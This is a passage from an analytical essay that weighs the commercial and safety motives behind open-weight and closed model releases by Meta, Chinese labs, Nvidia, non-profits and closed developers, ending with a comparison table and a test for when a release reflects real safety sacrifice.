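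OpenAI had less to gain from signing the letter in defence of open weights, since it mostly sells closed models, but signing did not oblige it to release anything. Forlini suggests that it signed because it feared the government would decide which models companies may offer. Weeks earlier, Washington had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. If that is right, OpenAI lobbied against some open-weight developers before signing the letter.

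The campaign seems to have worked. The administration turned to making American models more competitive, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing new models explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release.

### What the order of the reasons can show

The letter's later placement of safety is weak evidence that the signatories cared about it less. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a signatory, shared the letter on X the same day and put safety first. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, quotes him as writing that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty". Huang is unlikely to have changed his priorities between signing the letter and posting it.

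The order of the letter's arguments probably has more to do with persuasion. People who write to officials about American leadership naturally start with the economy, and people who expect an objection often make their case before answering it. The paragraph on safety is the longest in the letter. Most of the signatories joined after the text was finished, so they didn't choose its order. The letter doesn't mention China or Kimi K3, although the threat to Chinese models prompted it. Netscape's 1998 announcement similarly didn't mention Microsoft.

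The removal test gives a firmer answer. Chip makers, cloud companies and software firms would still have had good reason to sign the letter without its two paragraphs on safety, but many would have had little reason to sign if it had contained only those paragraphs. For example, it is hard to see why DoorDash, a food-delivery company on the list, would have signed a letter about testing AI models for hidden faults.

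### Meta

Zuckerberg set out Meta's case for open weights in a July 2024 essay, published when Meta released Llama 3.1. Apple's rules for the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want Meta to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He expected outside developers to make Llama cheaper and to build tools around it. Meta could afford to give it away because, he wrote, "selling access to AI models isn't our business model" (quoted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay in Favor of Open Source*). He also argued that open models would be safer, but his business reasons didn't depend on that argument.

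By the same reasoning, Meta should become less open once it starts selling access, and it did. It published weights for Llama 4 in April 2025. That July, Zuckerberg cited new safety concerns in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without its weights. Meta's shares rose 6% that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), though investors may have been reacting to the model rather than to the decision to withhold its weights.

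By August Meta was selling access to a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* lists a price of $1.25 per million input tokens, or $0.10 for customers who let Meta train future models on what they send. The 92% discount suggests that Meta values this data highly. Customers who run a downloaded model send Meta none, so C, the cost of publishing in the Tarn example, had risen.

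Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a different explanation for keeping Muse Spark closed. He told Bloomberg that early training "triggered some high risk areas", particularly in biology, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. Either reason would have been enough, so we can't tell from the April decision which one mattered.

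Meta's release of the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark on October 15 is more informative. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions additional safety training and reports that the model met the company's thresholds for release. But users can undo such training by fine-tuning the model, so it would not remove a danger that came from the model's knowledge of biology. Meta may have dealt with that knowledge in some other way, or decided that the model added little risk once people could download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

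Meta's commercial position had also changed, because it now had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports Wang as saying that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson also connects the release with the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from part of its paperwork. That exemption fits Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August under a permissive licence, better than Muse Spark Open, whose licence restricts commercial use.

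Competition helps explain the timing of Meta's release. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, points out that Mistral and the American start-up Reflection had just announced new models, but had not yet published the weights, when Meta released a stronger one. He writes that without Meta's and Reflection's models, Chinese companies would have had more than 20 open-weight models better than any Western one.

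Zuckerberg's argument changed along with Meta's business. In 2024 he wrote that releasing any one model did not give away a great advantage, because the next-best models were never far behind. In his Meta essay of 10 August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He argues there that safety depends on a balance of power. In his example, one person with a superintelligent lawyer would win cases unfairly, but courts would work better than they do now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks, but for biological weapons he relies more on controlling physical materials.

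In September, Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train advanced models without releasing them, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Keeping Muse Wonder closed doesn't strictly conflict with this, since people can use a closed model through its developer. But the principle has changed from letting anyone download models to letting anyone use them, which Meta can do while keeping control and charging for access.

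Meta would very probably have opened Llama even if openness did nothing for safety. It is less certain that Meta would have opened it without the help of outside developers, because Llama could free Meta from its rivals' platforms only if enough other people built on it. Speed is therefore much more likely than safety to have been a main reason for opening Llama.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI

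In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff's experience. He said the company lost little by publishing and earned respect, and that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work. He described open source as more a cultural choice than a commercial one. Safety was not among his reasons, most of which belong under O, as recruitment did for OpenAI's founders.

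Moonshot's reasons seem to have been similar. After the company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, one of its engineers, Justin Wong, wrote that it wanted a reputation that a closed model would not have earned. Outsiders had also started adapting K2 to other hardware within a day. Wong added that publishing weights forces a company to make the model itself good, because outsiders can run it without the surrounding product that might hide its weaknesses. This resembles the many-eyes argument, but he was writing about performance rather than danger.

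Z.AI gives a safety reason, the "open shield" against attackers that it promised with GLM-5.3. It also has a commercial reason: about 85% of its 2024 revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers, according to its stock market listing documents. Free weights are good advertising for that service because customers can try the model before paying anyone to install it.

American export controls have made openness more attractive to all three companies. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese firms focused on open models when they could not buy the best chips. A developer with too few chips to serve the whole world can still gain users everywhere by letting them run the model on their own machines. Running it locally also suits foreign companies that don't want to send their data to China.

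DeepSeek has published weights since its first models in 2023. Moonshot and Z.AI have changed their release policies, but none of the changes followed a discovery about safety. Moonshot kept its early models closed and began publishing weights in 2025, after the R1 model had made DeepSeek famous. Z.AI published some early models, kept its flagship closed in 2024 and opened it again in 2025.

Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, and until then only Moonshot could sell it. Z.AI later held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, citing safety, but it too was the only seller during the delay. The delay would be stronger evidence of a safety motive if Z.AI had also stopped selling the model.

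The companies may soon not be free to choose. Uren (2026) writes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, although Lichtenberg reports that President Xi Jinping presented China as the champion of openness in AI in a Shanghai speech a week before the American letter.

### Nvidia

Nvidia gains from open models because people need chips to run them. Suppose a group of hospitals has $10 million a year to spend on AI. If it buys from a closed developer that keeps 40% of the price, the developer has $6 million left to spend on computing. If the group runs a free model instead, it can spend nearly all of the $10 million on computing. Economists call two products complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other, and a company that sells one has good reason to want the other to be free.

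Open models also make Nvidia less dependent on its largest customers. Forlini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips. A hospital or a software start-up can't design chips, so the companies that run open models could become Nvidia's main customers.

Nvidia publishes its own Nemotron models, often with much of their training data. But it keeps CUDA proprietary. Most AI programmers use Nvidia's chips through this software, and it is a large part of why customers find it hard to switch to another chip maker. If Nvidia promoted openness mainly to prevent concentrated power, CUDA would be an obvious thing to open, because Nvidia dominates AI chips more than any laboratory dominates AI models.

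Nvidia's investments suggest the same. In the week of the letter, it put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's secretive company. Huang wrote in his post that the world needs both closed and open frontier models. Both kinds run on chips, which Nvidia sells. Nvidia's open security tools may well make AI safer, but the company would almost certainly promote open models even without that benefit.

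### EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI

Non-profits come closest to releasing models for the sake of safety. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. In 2021 one of its founders, Connor Leahy, defended the plan on safety grounds, arguing that researchers with little money needed access to large models to study their dangers. He also made an early version of the marginal-risk argument, that companies that could afford to train such models would have them anyway.

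Leahy's main argument for releasing EleutherAI's models was that they would help safety research. But many of the volunteers also enjoyed the work and thought that science should be open, so the group might have released the models even without his support. In 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, a safety company with a policy of keeping potentially dangerous findings secret, and he later campaigned for limits on the most powerful AI. His concern for safety led him first to release models and then to oppose releases as the models grew stronger.

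The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) says its main reason for open release is scientific understanding, which includes checking developers' safety claims. Its releases fit that reason because they include training data and copies of the model saved during training, which companies that only want to use a model rarely need. In 2023 Ai2 published its training data under a licence that restricted harmful uses, and in 2024 it replaced that licence with a more permissive one. It was evidently willing to give up a modest safeguard to make the data easier to use.

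Non-profits also need money, and Ai2 depends partly on a company that sells chips. In 2025 Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation promised Ai2 $152 million to build open models, about half of it from Nvidia. EleutherAI signed the July letter. Ai2 was not on the list in early August, though it may not have got round to signing. Neither organisation makes frontier models, so they give up few sales by releasing their models openly, and those models add little to what an attacker could already download.

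### Closed developers

A company that keeps its weights private can say it is preventing misuse, but it is also preventing customers from running the model without paying. Critics who attribute Meta's openness to self-interest can't fairly accept Anthropic's secrecy as a matter of principle.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, such laboratories or their allies had suggested banning open-source models. Amodei denies that Anthropic ever advocated a ban. His denial and the source's account could both be true, since the source did not name the laboratories. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by The Decoder, thought the dispute was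 mostly about money and market power, with security added on.

Anthropic's conduct partly fits that view. Axios reports that when the White House raised the security flaw that led to June's export controls, Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Anthropic may have been right, but any company might play down a problem that threatened its sales.

Some of Anthropic's other actions are harder to explain by profit. It opposed a ban, and it lost goodwill by refusing to sign the letter. Amodei also signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, with more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the petition's request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A real slowdown would reduce Anthropic's growth, but it would also slow its rivals, and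 Anthropic gives up very little by asking for the tools.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter that Anthropic rejected, yet all three keep the weights of their best models private. The products a company sells appear to predict what it releases better than the letters it signs.

| Developer | Stated reasons for openness or secrecy | What it gains | What it withholds | Changes of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
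| Meta | Independence from rivals, outside improvements, balance of power | Tools built by others, influence over developers | Weights of Muse Wonder | Closed Muse Spark in April 2026, opened a version in October |
| DeepSeek | Respect, culture, recruitment | Staff, worldwide use | Training data | None since 2023 |
| Moonshot | Reputation, outside help, better models | Users it lacks the chips to serve | Training data | Opened its main models in 2025 |
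| Z.AI | Cyber defence, wider use | Customers for installation | Training data | Closed its flagship in 2024, reopened it in 2025 |
| Nvidia | Security, innovation, sovereignty | Demand for chips | CUDA and chip designs | Campaigned publicly from July 2026 |
| EleutherAI | Safety research, open science | Standing, grants | Very little | None, though a founder later opposed such releases |
| Ai2 | Scientific study, checking safety claims | Standing, grants | Very little | Loosened its data licence in 2024 |
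| Anthropic | Preventing misuse | Sales of access | Weights, most training methods | Limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Safety and competition | Sales of access | Weights of its best models | Closed GPT-3 in 2020, published gpt-oss in 2025 |

### Acting on safety at a loss

A developer's stated reasons are easiest to believe when acting on them costs it money. Suppose a developer called Tarn could earn $50 million by keeping a model closed and $20 million by publishing it and selling support. Publishing would lose it $30 million, so profit can't be the reason. The reason still might not be safety, because people also give up money for other causes. Stallman, for example, accepted lower pay for programmers for the sake of users' freedom. To show that safety was the reason, the release would also have to suit a safety purpose, for example by including the data and saved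 copies of the model that researchers need and leaving out dangerous knowledge, and it would have to do more for safety than sharing the model privately with vetted researchers.

Withholding a model is clearer evidence that a developer puts safety first, but only if the developer also stops selling access to it. A closed developer gives up nothing by keeping the weights private while selling access. If Tarn refused to sell a finished model until it had fixed a danger, let independent evaluators confirm the problem, and then sold the model after fixing it, outsiders would have good reason to think that safety came first.

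Most well-known cases don't meet this standard. Google DeepMind designed Gemma Scope for safety researchers, but gave up no significant sales by publishing it. OpenAI had no product to lose when it held back GPT-2. Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private but used the model in its own chatbot, and Z.AI kept selling GLM-5.3 throughout the delay.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight laboratories report trouble raising money because investors see less profit in a model whose weights are free. But these companies also use openness to attract customers, so their trouble raising money doesn't show that they release weights for safety. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. This would give developers a commercial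 reason to make open models safer, so their motives would matter less.

Mythos Preview comes closest to the standard. Many customers would have paid for the model in April 2026, but Anthropic limited it to the organisations in Project Glasswing and gave them free credits. The restriction brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity, and the company may not have had enough computers to serve everyone, so its net loss is uncertain. Still, the stated danger was real, and Anthropic gave access to people who could reduce it.

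Anthropic's sacrifice, whatever its size, came from delaying sales of a closed model. No frontier developer has made a comparable sacrifice through openness, which would mean publishing the weights of its best-selling model to help safety researchers and accepting the lost revenue.
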